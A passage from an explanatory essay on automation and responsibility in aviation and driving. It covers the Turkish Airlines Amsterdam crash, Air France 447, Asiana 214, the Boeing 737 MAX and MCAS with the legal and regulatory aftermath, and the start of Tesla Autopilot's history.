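The Board gave several reasons for this. Controllers had lined the aircraft up so that it had to descend on to its approach path from above, so at first the crew expected low power. The pilots were still working through the landing checklist, and the captain was also instructing the first officer. A third pilot, meant to catch mistakes, was passing messages to and from the cabin crew. Under Turkish Airlines' rules, the pilots should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet because they had not finished preparing to land.

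When the warning came, the first officer pushed the thrust levers forward. The captain took over, and the autothrottle, which was still engaged, pulled the levers back to idle. Nine seconds passed between the warning and full power, by which time the aircraft was too low to recover.

Boeing had known about this kind of failure since at least 2004, when its safety review board considered two cases in which false readings had triggered the same mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After a statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing decided that pilots would get enough warning to step in. Very few of the roughly 400,000 technical reports it received each year concerned this problem, and crews had coped with it before. Two comparable incidents happened shortly before the crash, but the pilots did not report them because the fault did not recur. Successful recoveries can therefore support the maker's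 assumption that pilots will cope, and if they go unreported, the maker does not learn how often pilots have to.

From 2006 Boeing fitted new aircraft with software that compared the two altimeters, and offered the update for hundreds of older ones, The New York Times reported. The update did not work with the autothrottle computer on some aircraft, including the one that crashed, and Boeing produced a compatible version only after the accident. The Dutch Safety Board found that even the comparison software did not fully prevent the unwanted idle mode.

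### The dispute over the Dutch report

The Dutch Safety Board's main conclusion covers the altimeter, the autothrottle, the controllers' instructions and the crew's mistakes, but does not name Boeing. Elsewhere the Board wrote that Boeing and the FAA could have recognised the danger, and that Boeing should have told airlines about it in 2004.

The New York Times found that the Board had removed or toned down criticism of Boeing after objections from an American team that included the company, the NTSB and the FAA. A draft had called it "remarkable" that Boeing left some older aircraft without a version of the software update. The Americans replied that no one had identified an unacceptable risk, and the Board deleted the remark. It also added comments that put more emphasis on the pilots' errors. The Board had commissioned a 129-page study from Dekker, who, five years before the crash, had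 criticised the use of "complacency" as an explanation. He acknowledged the pilots' fatal mistakes but also blamed Boeing for an autothrottle that could go wrong because of one faulty sensor. The New York Times' *A Decade Later, Dutch Officials Publish a Study Critical of Boeing* reports that the Board kept the study confidential until 2020 and published it the day after the newspaper described its findings.

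The newspaper had compared the crash to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which a single faulty sensor also triggered a powerful automatic command. Boeing answered that the accidents involved "fundamentally different system inputs and phases of flight", and that manufacturers typically work with investigators. Joe Sedor, who led the American team for the NTSB, said that investigators often change drafts after receiving comments, and that it was not unusual for US officials to submit theirs jointly with Boeing. Boeing's chief executive declined an invitation to discuss the crash with the Dutch parliament. *Boeing boss refuses to discuss Turkish Airlines crash with Dutch authorities* (NL Times, 2020) reports a letter in which the company said it was following the NTSB, which was not attending either.

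The Board said it had used the parts of Dekker's study it considered relevant. It also maintained that its 2010 report had made clear that Boeing bore a "key responsibility" for the crash, according to Euronews (2020). FlightGlobal's *Dutch reject notion of US pressure during Turkish 737 crash probe* reported that the Board's investigators denied softening the report under American pressure.

The Board published the objections in its 2010 report, which includes an appendix of about 80 pages with comments from the American team and the other parties, and the Board's replies. One of the experts who criticised the report had supervised Dekker's doctorate, and two had studied under him. But an unnamed senior FAA official also praised Dekker's study, and the newspaper's comparison of the draft with the final text does not depend on any of these people. There is strong evidence that the Board softened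 its criticism after American objections, but it is much harder to tell whether it gave way to pressure or was persuaded.

### Air France 447, 2009

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked its pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. The computers received inconsistent speeds, so the autopilot and autothrust (Airbus's term for autothrottle) disconnected. The flight controls also switched to alternate law, a mode without the protection that normally keeps an Airbus from stalling. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. About four minutes later the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

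France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in its 2012 final report that the false airspeed readings had lasted about a minute at most. In that time the pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed towards 38,000 feet, losing speed. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The A330 stalled and fell with its nose still high.

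Nobody can be sure what the pilots believed. The BEA thought they might have feared they were flying too fast, and that brief stall warnings at the start might have seemed false. The flight director, a pair of guidance bars that show a pilot how to steer, disappeared and returned several times, and at times showed a nose-up command. If the pilot followed it, he made an error of commission. The stall warning was also confusing, because it stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers treated their data as invalid, and returned when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

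The crew's working instruments still showed a high nose, strong engine power and a rapid loss of height. The crew also did not apply Air France's procedure for unreliable airspeed. The BEA's account of the causes starts with the blocked probes but consists mainly of things the crew did or failed to do. The BEA explains these by factors outside the crew's control, such as the lack of training in manual flying at high altitude and the lack of a clear message that the airspeeds disagreed.

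Automation bias describes little of this accident, since most of the automation was already off when the crew made its worst mistakes. Bainbridge's 1983 argument fits better. The autopilot flew in easy conditions and disconnected in difficult ones, leaving control to pilots who had hardly ever flown by hand at that altitude.

### The criminal case against Airbus and Air France

Investigating judges dropped the involuntary manslaughter case over Air France 447 in 2019, but the prosecution appealed, and Air France and Airbus went on trial in 2022, according to razomua.media's *17 years after AF447 disaster*. Lawyers for the victims' families argued that both companies knew about the problem with the pitot tubes and that the pilots had no training for such an emergency. Air France had put off replacing the tubes while it waited for Airbus's recommendations. Both companies denied criminal liability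 and blamed pilot error.

In April 2023 the court acquitted them. It found that they had made mistakes, but that nobody had proved these mistakes caused the crash. Prosecutors had asked for an acquittal but later appealed.

On 21 May 2026, after an eight-week appeal trial, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies and held them "solely and entirely responsible", as AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reports. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. The lower court had treated the pilots' errors as a break between the companies' mistakes and the deaths, but the appeal court treated them as a consequence of those mistakes. Airways' *Air France Airbus found guilty in AF447 crash* reports that, in the court's view, the companies should have dealt sooner with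 known risks, including icing of the pitot tubes and inadequate pilot training.

Airbus and Air France each received the maximum fine of €225,000, which is less than €1,000 for each person who died. A fine that small gives a company little financial reason to change a design, though a conviction may damage its reputation and orders. Both companies said they would appeal, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026).

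### Asiana 214, San Francisco, 2013

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 in working order, approached San Francisco too low and slow in clear weather and struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777, and the instructor beside him was supervising a trainee captain for the first time. The airport's electronic glide path was out of service, so the pilots had to judge the descent largely by eye.

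The NTSB's 2014 report describes how the autothrottle stopped controlling the speed. The aircraft was too high, and the pilot chose an autopilot mode that he expected to bring it down faster. That mode aimed for the altitude the crew had set on the control panel, 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, so the aircraft began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode that leaves the levers where the pilot put them. He believed the autothrottle would still add power if the speed fell too far, which it did in some modes but not in HOLD.

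The displays showed HOLD, the levers were at idle, and lights beside the runway showed that the aircraft was now too low. The airspeed fell from the intended 137 knots to about 103. At around 200 feet, at least one pilot realised that they were low and slow, but the crew did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, which was too late.

The NTSB said the probable cause was the crew's handling of the descent, accidental loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and late attempt to go around. It said contributing factors included the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, and inadequate descriptions of them in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. An FAA test pilot had raised concerns about the same behaviour during certification of the newer Boeing 787, and Boeing had added an explanation to that aircraft's manual that 777 pilots needed just as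 much.

Boeing rejected the finding that its automatic flight system had contributed to the accident. It said that airlines had used the system for more than 200 million flight hours, with 55 million safe landings. This record is good evidence that the system is safe in ordinary use, but much weaker evidence that pilots understand an unusual mode, because most landings never depend on it. Asiana accepted that its crew was partly at fault, but also blamed the autothrottle's logic.

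### Airbus and Boeing design philosophies

Since the A320 entered service in 1988, Airbus has used computers to enforce limits on what a pilot can make an aircraft do. In normal conditions, a pilot who pulls the stick fully back gets the steepest safe angle without stalling. On the 777 and 787, Boeing makes the controls harder to move near the limits, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can exceed them. Airbus's approach prevents more mistakes, but Boeing's lets the pilot override the computer when it is wrong.

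The companies also differ in what pilots can see and feel. Boeing links the two pilots' control columns, and its thrust levers move when the autothrottle changes the power. Airbus gives each pilot a separate sidestick, and its thrust levers stay still under autothrust. The BEA noted that the second co-pilot on Air France 447 could not easily tell what stick inputs his colleague was making. Stall protection may also lead pilots to believe that they can safely pull back hard, which is untrue once the protection is lost.

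Boeing's visible cues help only if someone has attention to spare for them, however, and they did not prevent the accidents at Amsterdam and San Francisco. At Amsterdam the thrust levers physically moved back to idle, and at San Francisco the pilot had moved them there himself.

### What regulators did

The FAA had begun studying these problems before Cali. In April 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people, after its pilots struggled against an autopilot mode that one of them had accidentally switched on. The FAA set up a team of specialists, which published *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* in June 1996. The team found that pilots often misunderstood what the automation was doing and why. It saw these weaknesses across manufacturers and airlines, so it did not blame the accidents on a few crews. Its 51 recommendations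 covered design, training and certification, including a bigger role for human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

Turning this into a design rule took more than a decade. Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, adopted a standard called CS 25.1302 in 2007, and the FAA followed with its own version, 14 CFR 25.1302, in 2013. The maker of a new airliner has to show that trained pilots can safely do everything the cockpit equipment requires of them. The equipment must:

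- give pilots the information they need for each task, in a clear form
- make them aware of the effects of their actions where safety depends on it
- behave predictably and let them intervene
- help them, as far as practicable, to manage the errors that a maker can reasonably expect.

The last requirement matters most for blame because it requires designers to deal with foreseeable pilot error. It excludes errors of skill in manual flying, so it would not cover how the Air France pilot pulled on his stick, but it could arguably cover a stall warning that restarts when the pilot does the right thing. The words "as far as practicable" also let manufacturers argue about how much they must do. Regulators had certified all four of these aircraft types before 2007, too early for the rule to apply.

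Regulators also advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. In January 2013 the FAA issued a non-binding safety alert warning that continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual skills, and EASA gave similar advice that spring. Six months after the FAA's alert, when an Asiana airliner crashed, the airline's policy was to use automation as fully as possible. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew manually.

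Hand-flying may not restore every skill that pilots lose. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact, even when they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. The Cali crew had this kind of trouble. A pilot who turns off the autopilot but still follows the computer's map and guidance bars gets little practice at this thinking.

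### The fall in accident rates

Flying became much safer over the period in which airlines adopted this automation. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety*, estimated that passengers' risk of death worldwide was about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968 to 1977, and one in 13.7 million in 2018 to 2022. In its yearly accident statistics, Airbus credits map displays and flight management computers with reducing crashes into terrain, and its stall protection with reducing losses of control.

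Some of this credit is clearly deserved. Flight International wrote that a newer ground proximity warning system, which compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain, would probably have prevented the Cali crash. More automation was therefore part of the remedy, even though automation had contributed to the accident. But engines, weather forecasting, air traffic control and training improved over the same decades, and the airlines that buy the newest aircraft may also be the best run. Comparisons between generations of aircraft cannot easily separate these effects, and Airbus has a commercial interest in crediting its designs.

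Even if automation deserves most of the credit, a particular design may still have been unreasonable. Like the aid in Skitka's experiment, an airliner's automation can improve results overall and still cause errors. Makers can often reduce the harm without giving up the benefit. From 2006, the autothrottle on new Boeing 737s compared two altimeters, which made it no less useful on an ordinary flight.

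## 2011 to 2026: the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, Boeing's successor to the type that crashed at Amsterdam, entered service in 2017 with software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two of the new aircraft crashed within five months of each other. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

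Much of the evidence about Boeing's decisions comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The report is harsh on Boeing, but it quotes the company's own emails, test records and written replies.

### How MCAS worked

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient A320, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft in response, so it put larger engines on the 737. The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits low to the ground, and the previous version's engines had only 17 inches of clearance. Boeing therefore mounted the new engines further forward and higher up.

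This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The nose tended to rise further, bringing the aircraft closer to a stall. In one test manoeuvre, a tightening high-speed turn, the control column also lost some of its resistance as the pilot pulled back, although FAA rules require a smooth feel.

Boeing first tried small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem. It then added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, describes how it operated:

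1. MCAS could act only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps fully retracted.
2. It read the angle of attack from one of the two sensors on the aircraft's nose.
3. If the angle passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
4. Once the angle fell below the threshold, it moved the stabiliser back.
5. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the angle still read high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

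If the sensor gave a false high reading, the system never reached the fourth step. Each time the pilots corrected the nose, the system pushed it down again five seconds later. To end the cycle, they had to flip two cutout switches, which disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor, and then turn a wheel by hand to adjust the stabiliser.

In Boeing's original design, MCAS acted only during rare high-speed manoeuvres and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 test pilots found that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and extended MCAS to lower speeds, which meant it could act shortly after take-off.

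Boeing had already built a more cautious version of MCAS for a US Air Force tanker, the KC-46. According to the House Committee, that version used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation and had limited power to push the nose down. Pilots could also override it by pulling back on the controls, which fit Boeing's usual philosophy of leaving the pilot in charge. On the MAX, pulling back did not switch MCAS off, and Boeing did not tell 737 pilots that the system existed. Kahn and colleagues recommend that a maker who departs from its usual design philosophy should justify the change and explain it to existing users.

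### The four-second assumption

Under FAA guidance, no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, which usually means the loss of the aircraft. Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". At that level, the rules did not require MCAS to use a second sensor.

The classification depended on how Boeing expected pilots to respond. According to the NTSB, the company assumed pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed they would immediately re-trim the aircraft and, if the problem continued, follow the memorised runaway-stabiliser procedure. FAA guidance presumed that pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser and respond within four seconds.

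Boeing had evidence from the start that some pilots might respond too slowly. In a simulator test in 2012, one of its test pilots responded in about four seconds with a colleague's help. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic", because it was then too late to stop the aircraft from going too fast. A Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether they should assume that some pilots would be slow to recognise the problem, and raise the classification. Boeing recorded the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Committee found no evidence that it told the FAA. Boeing said it was not required to share those documents.

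The test showed that a professional test pilot could take more than twice as long to respond as the guidance assumed. It did not reproduce the conditions of the crashes, because it used the earlier version of MCAS, in a turn that airline pilots would not normally fly.

Boeing also made the failure easier to recognise in the simulator than it would be in flight. Its engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate a faulty sensor. In flight, a faulty sensor would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and trigger alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. An airline crew would therefore have to diagnose several problems at once, rather than the single problem the test pilots faced.

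After the 2016 redesign, Boeing's pilots tried MCAS again in a simulator and left the classification unchanged. The company later acknowledged to the FAA that it had not redone its analyses of what would happen if one or more components failed.

Little evidence supported the four-second figure. An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found no studies that supported the FAA's guidance on how quickly pilots recognise and react to a failure. The panel noted that pilots in real accidents may take much longer.

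In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after MCAS had worked against a test pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft, colleagues discussed faulty readings and repeated activation. One wrote, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down if the data were faulty. Another warned that a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but did not consider this a safety issue. Participants in a meeting two days later concluded that Boeing did not need to redesign the system.

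### The two crashes

MCAS first went wrong in airline service the day before the Lion Air crash, on the same aircraft with a different crew. A mechanic had just replaced the left sensor with a refurbished one that read about 20 degrees too high. The crew countered several nose-down movements before the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he switched it off for the rest of the flight. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit had recognised what was happening and told the others what to do.

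| | Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much higher the left sensor read than the right | About 20 degrees | About 20 degrees | About 59 degrees |
| Length of the first MCAS movement | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Use of the cutout switches | Yes, after several movements | No | Yes, but electric trim later came back on |
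| Outcome | Landed safely | Crashed about 13 minutes after take-off | Crashed about 6 minutes after take-off |

On Flight 610, the captain's stick shaker went off during take-off, and the captain's and first officer's instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. The first officer asked air traffic control what altitude and speed it had for the plane. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew corrected this, and about five seconds later MCAS activated again.

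The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting. They probably did not know this, since they then retracted the flaps. Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered each movement until the last few, which they corrected only in part.

Within days, Boeing and the FAA issued notices telling pilots to use the runaway stabiliser procedure if a faulty sensor caused the nose to drop repeatedly. Neither notice named MCAS, although Boeing described it in a message to airlines on 10 November after they asked about it. In December the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

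On Flight 302, the left sensor failed shortly after take-off and set off a similar group of warnings. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain began to re-trim about three seconds after the movement ended, or 12 seconds after it started. He was probably already pulling back on the column, but he took three times as long to re-trim as Boeing had assumed.

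MCAS acted again five seconds after he finished. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and used them, as the new instructions required. But they had not yet rebalanced the aircraft, so they had to keep pulling hard to hold the nose up. AirlineRatings' *NTSB says MAX certification underestimated pilot experience* reports that the aircraft was by then going too fast to trim by hand. About 32 seconds before impact, the electric trim was working again and the crew made two brief corrections. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

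### Where the misplaced trust lay

Neither crew showed automation bias towards MCAS. Both tried to counteract it, and most pilots had never heard of it before the first crash. In the 2009 Amsterdam accident, by contrast, a single faulty sensor gave the autothrottle a false reading while the crew trusted the automation to hold their speed.

Boeing and the FAA misplaced their trust. Boeing's engineers let powerful software act on one sensor, although the aircraft had two. They relied on pilots to correct any mistake but never tested whether pilots could do so with all the accompanying alarms. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA assumed they would.

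Bainbridge warned in 1983 that designers should not count on a person to catch a failure that develops within seconds. In its safety assessment of MCAS, Boeing relied on pilots to do this. They were in effect a safety component of the system, although Boeing had not told them so.

The FAA was poorly placed to notice problems with MCAS. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, whose employees then checked compliance on the regulator's behalf. Different FAA offices received information about MCAS in fragments. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team believed that FAA specialists would probably have examined the system more closely if they had understood all of it.

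### What Boeing stood to gain

Airlines save money if pilots can move to a new version of an aircraft without simulator training. Boeing made this a design objective for the MAX. Pilots who flew the previous 737 would need only a computer-based course, which the FAA estimated would take about two hours.

Boeing had a direct financial stake in whether the FAA required simulator training for the MAX. In a 2011 contract, it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA did. Southwest described the clause in a letter to the House Committee. The airline had ordered 200 aircraft and had options on another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million on this contract alone.

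Boeing's internal records show that this goal influenced technical decisions. In 2013 the company rejected a backup airspeed indicator partly because it might have led to simulator training. At a meeting the same year, employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing Speed Trim system. According to the minutes, if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact".

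On 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS. About three hours later, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it, or whether anyone had coordinated the approval and the request.

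Forkner also discouraged airlines from training pilots in simulators. In 2017 he told colleagues that Boeing would go "face to face with any regulator" who tried to require it. That year he talked at least one foreign airline out of the training, and he later wrote that his efforts saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$".

Every MAX was supposed to have an alert that warned when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional display, so it was inoperative on more than 80 per cent of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020, when it launched a larger model. A year after the discovery, it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked. Boeing did not tell the FAA or airlines about the error until after the Lion Air crash.

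The alert would not have stopped MCAS, and it would have added another message to the many the pilots already faced. It might have been more useful after the earlier flight, when it could have pointed Lion Air's engineers to the faulty sensor. There is little sign that Boeing saved much money by delaying this fix. The records on simulator training are stronger evidence that commercial aims affected safety.

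### Boeing's defence

Boeing argued that it had followed the rules. Its assumptions about pilots were the ones it used for all its aircraft, and the NTSB found them consistent with FAA requirements and guidance. The FAA's draft review after the Lion Air crash identified no breach of its regulations in Boeing's certification of MCAS. If Boeing did follow the rules, the rules were inadequate, and other manufacturers may have relied on the same assumptions. The NTSB recommended that the FAA check other airliners for this reason.

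The company also denied hiding the redesign. It told the House Committee that it had repeatedly informed the FAA that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff had seen the system operate during flight tests. It described MCAS as an extension of Speed Trim, and the committee accepted that this was technically accurate. Boeing said its engineers and pilots had considered repeated activation and judged that crews could handle it with well-understood techniques.

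Boeing's defence is partly persuasive. People at the FAA knew of MCAS, and the first Lion Air crew to face the fault survived it. But even with an extra pilot to help, that crew countered several movements before trying the cutout switches. The defence also does not explain why Boeing left MCAS out of the manual when it expected pilots to correct the system within seconds.

### The part played by crews and airlines

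Indonesia's final report on Flight 610, published in 2019, criticised Boeing's design but named other causes too. A repair company in Florida had miscalibrated the sensor, and investigators could not confirm that Lion Air's mechanics had tested it properly. The mechanic's photographs, supposedly of the test, showed a different aircraft. The captain of the previous flight had reported several alerts but had not mentioned using the cutout switches, so the next crew did not know what had worked. The investigators also found weaknesses in how the accident crew communicated and used their checklists.

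Investigators disagreed more sharply about the Ethiopian crash. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, concentrated on MCAS. American investigators agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause, but said the report should have added the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and failure to reduce engine power. They also faulted the airline for not preparing its crews well enough after the Lion Air crash. They believed the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures.

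Three of the four pilots were experienced. Both Lion Air pilots had more than 4,000 hours on 737s, and the Ethiopian Airlines captain had over 5,500. But his first officer had only 207, and the captain had reportedly not trained on the airline's MAX simulator.

Boeing had to design the MAX for the pilots who would actually fly it, so the design was at fault even though a better-prepared crew might well have saved either aircraft. In its 2019 recommendations, the NTSB asked why Boeing's assessment had not allowed for responses like those of the two crews. It deliberately did not analyse the pilots' actions.

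### Criminal and civil cases

Boeing's first public response to Indonesia's preliminary report, in November 2018, drew attention to maintenance and the crew's actions. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Boeing had already decided internally that MCAS was a safety problem it needed to fix. In 2022 the company paid $200 million, and its former chief executive Dennis Muilenburg $1 million, to settle charges of misleading investors, without admitting or denying the findings. Boeing's early emphasis on the crew resembles what the researcher M. C. Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which a human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

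In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA. The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company met certain conditions. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS and agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion. About 70 per cent of this was compensation for airlines, while the victims' families received $500 million.

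The remaining $243.6 million was a criminal penalty, which the Justice Department based on what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. A penalty equal to the saving does little by itself to deter a company, since it leaves the company no worse off than if it had obeyed the law. Boeing's larger losses came from compensation and from the 20 months when US airlines could not fly the MAX.

Forkner was the only person prosecutors charged over the MAX. They said he had learned in 2016 that MCAS worked at low speeds and had concealed this from the FAA. His lawyers said Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that he was a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. Boeing's admission of the deception did not bind the jury, and the company remained responsible for it after the acquittal.

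The case against Boeing reopened after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024, two days before the three-year agreement was due to end. The Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million and accept an independent monitor. Many of the families objected that the deal was too lenient.

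Judge Reed O'Connor rejected Boeing's plea agreement in December 2024. He objected to a diversity provision for the government's choice of monitor and to the court's limited role in supervising Boeing. In 2025 the Justice Department replaced the plea with an agreement not to prosecute. Boeing would pay or invest about $1.1 billion, including an additional $444.5 million for the crash victims' families, but would avoid a conviction and an independent monitor. O'Connor dismissed the case that November. He doubted the agreement served the public interest, but said he had no authority to refuse. Some families asked a federal appeals court to overturn his decision.

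Boeing settled most of the civil claims before trial. In 2021 it accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash and agreed not to blame the pilots. In return, the families gave up their claims to punitive damages, so juries in these cases decide only how much compensation to award. The first jury to reach a verdict, in Chicago in November 2025, awarded $28.45 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant. Boeing agreed not to appeal.

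The settlement gave the families a quicker route to compensation and formally cleared the pilots of blame in those cases. It also meant no civil jury would decide whether Boeing's conduct deserved punishment.

### The redesign and the 2020 Act

The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020 with a much weaker MCAS. The new software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they disagree. It pushes the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the column. These changes resemble safeguards Boeing had already put in the Air Force tanker. The FAA also required pilots to train in a simulator, which Boeing had spent years trying to avoid.

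The following month, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Under the act, the FAA must require safety assessments that use realistic pilot response times and cover how a failure would affect the whole aircraft. Manufacturers must give the FAA the assumptions behind each assessment and update the assessment when they change the design. If these rules had applied to the MAX, Boeing would have had to reassess MCAS after the 2016 redesign and defend the four-second assumption.

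The Act also requires manufacturers to disclose any system that can change an airliner's flight path or speed without a command from the crew, including how it might fail. A company or employee who knowingly withholds such information can face civil penalties. Boeing could no longer lawfully leave a finding like its ten-second result undisclosed, provided that it recognised the information as critical to safety, but its engineers had not recognised MCAS as a safety-critical system.

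The FAA has carried out parts of the Act. In 2024 it required aircraft manufacturers to run formal systems for finding and managing safety risks, and issued a broader rule on how they must assess failures. That rule does not set a new figure to replace the four-second pilot response time, so much still depends on what manufacturers and the FAA judge to be realistic. Also in 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing's senior managers and other employees had very different views of the company's safety culture.

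Congress later weakened one requirement. The Act barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern alerting system that helps pilots decide which warning to deal with first. The 737 is Boeing's only airliner without one, because the FAA had accepted the company's argument that fitting it to the MAX would be impractical and too expensive. Two more versions of the MAX were not ready by the deadline, and Congress exempted them. In exchange, Boeing had to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings, on existing aircraft as well as the new versions. Boeing had argued that pilots would be safer if all versions of the MAX had similar cockpits. That concern is reasonable, but the exemption also spared the company an expensive redesign.

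## 2013 to 2019: carmakers ask drivers to supervise

Google and Tesla each developed software that could steer a car along a motorway. By 2015 they had reached opposite conclusions about whether ordinary drivers could supervise it.

### Google's retreat and Tesla's launch

In 2012 Google let employees from outside its self-driving project commute in cars that drove themselves on the motorway. The employees promised to watch the road the whole time and knew a camera was filming them, but some soon stopped watching. According to an account Google published in 2015, one man turned round at 65 mph to look on the back seat for his laptop to charge his phone with. John Krafcik, who later ran the project under its new name, Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that testers had also napped and put on make-up.

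Google concluded that people quickly come to trust such a system and then struggle to take over, because they have lost track of the traffic around them. It published no figures from the trial, so outsiders cannot tell how common the lapses were. But customers would have had less reason to pay attention than employees who had promised to do so and were being filmed. Google dropped the motorway product and set out to build a car that needed no supervision. Its 2014 prototype had no steering wheel or pedals.

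Google lost little by waiting, because it sold no cars and its advertising business could pay for years of testing. It still faced the problem with its own test drivers, who had to supervise prototypes on public roads.

In October 2015 Tesla sent owners a software update that switched on Autopilot, a Level 2 system that combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver remained responsible at all times. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, explained the decision to release it in a post in July 2016, three weeks after the first US death involving Autopilot became public. He wrote that the system, "when used correctly", was already much safer than a person driving alone, so it would be "morally reprehensible" to delay it for fear of bad press or lawsuits. He also expected regulators to want about six billion miles of evidence before they approved fully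 self-driving cars, and said Tesla's fleet was adding just over three million miles a day.

Musk's safety argument depends on enough people using the system correctly, which Google's trial had put in doubt. The mileage he points to is an advantage for Tesla, whose customers paid for the system and also supplied the test miles. By 2024 an enhanced version of Autopilot cost $6,000 and the Full Self-Driving option $12,000, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2024).

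Tesla also had a warning from one of its own executives. On 25 March 2016 Jon McNeill, then the company's president, emailed the head of automated driving after trying Autopilot, and copied in Musk. He praised the system but wrote that he had been "blowing by exits because I was immersed in emails or calls", Reuters reported. He added that this was not a recommended use. Reuters could not establish whether either recipient read the email. This is only one anecdote, but McNeill had every reason to know that drivers were supposed to pay attention.

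### Williston, 2016

Six weeks after McNeill's email, on 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit the side of a lorry that was turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. The car was travelling at 74 mph where the limit was 65, and neither the driver nor Autopilot braked.

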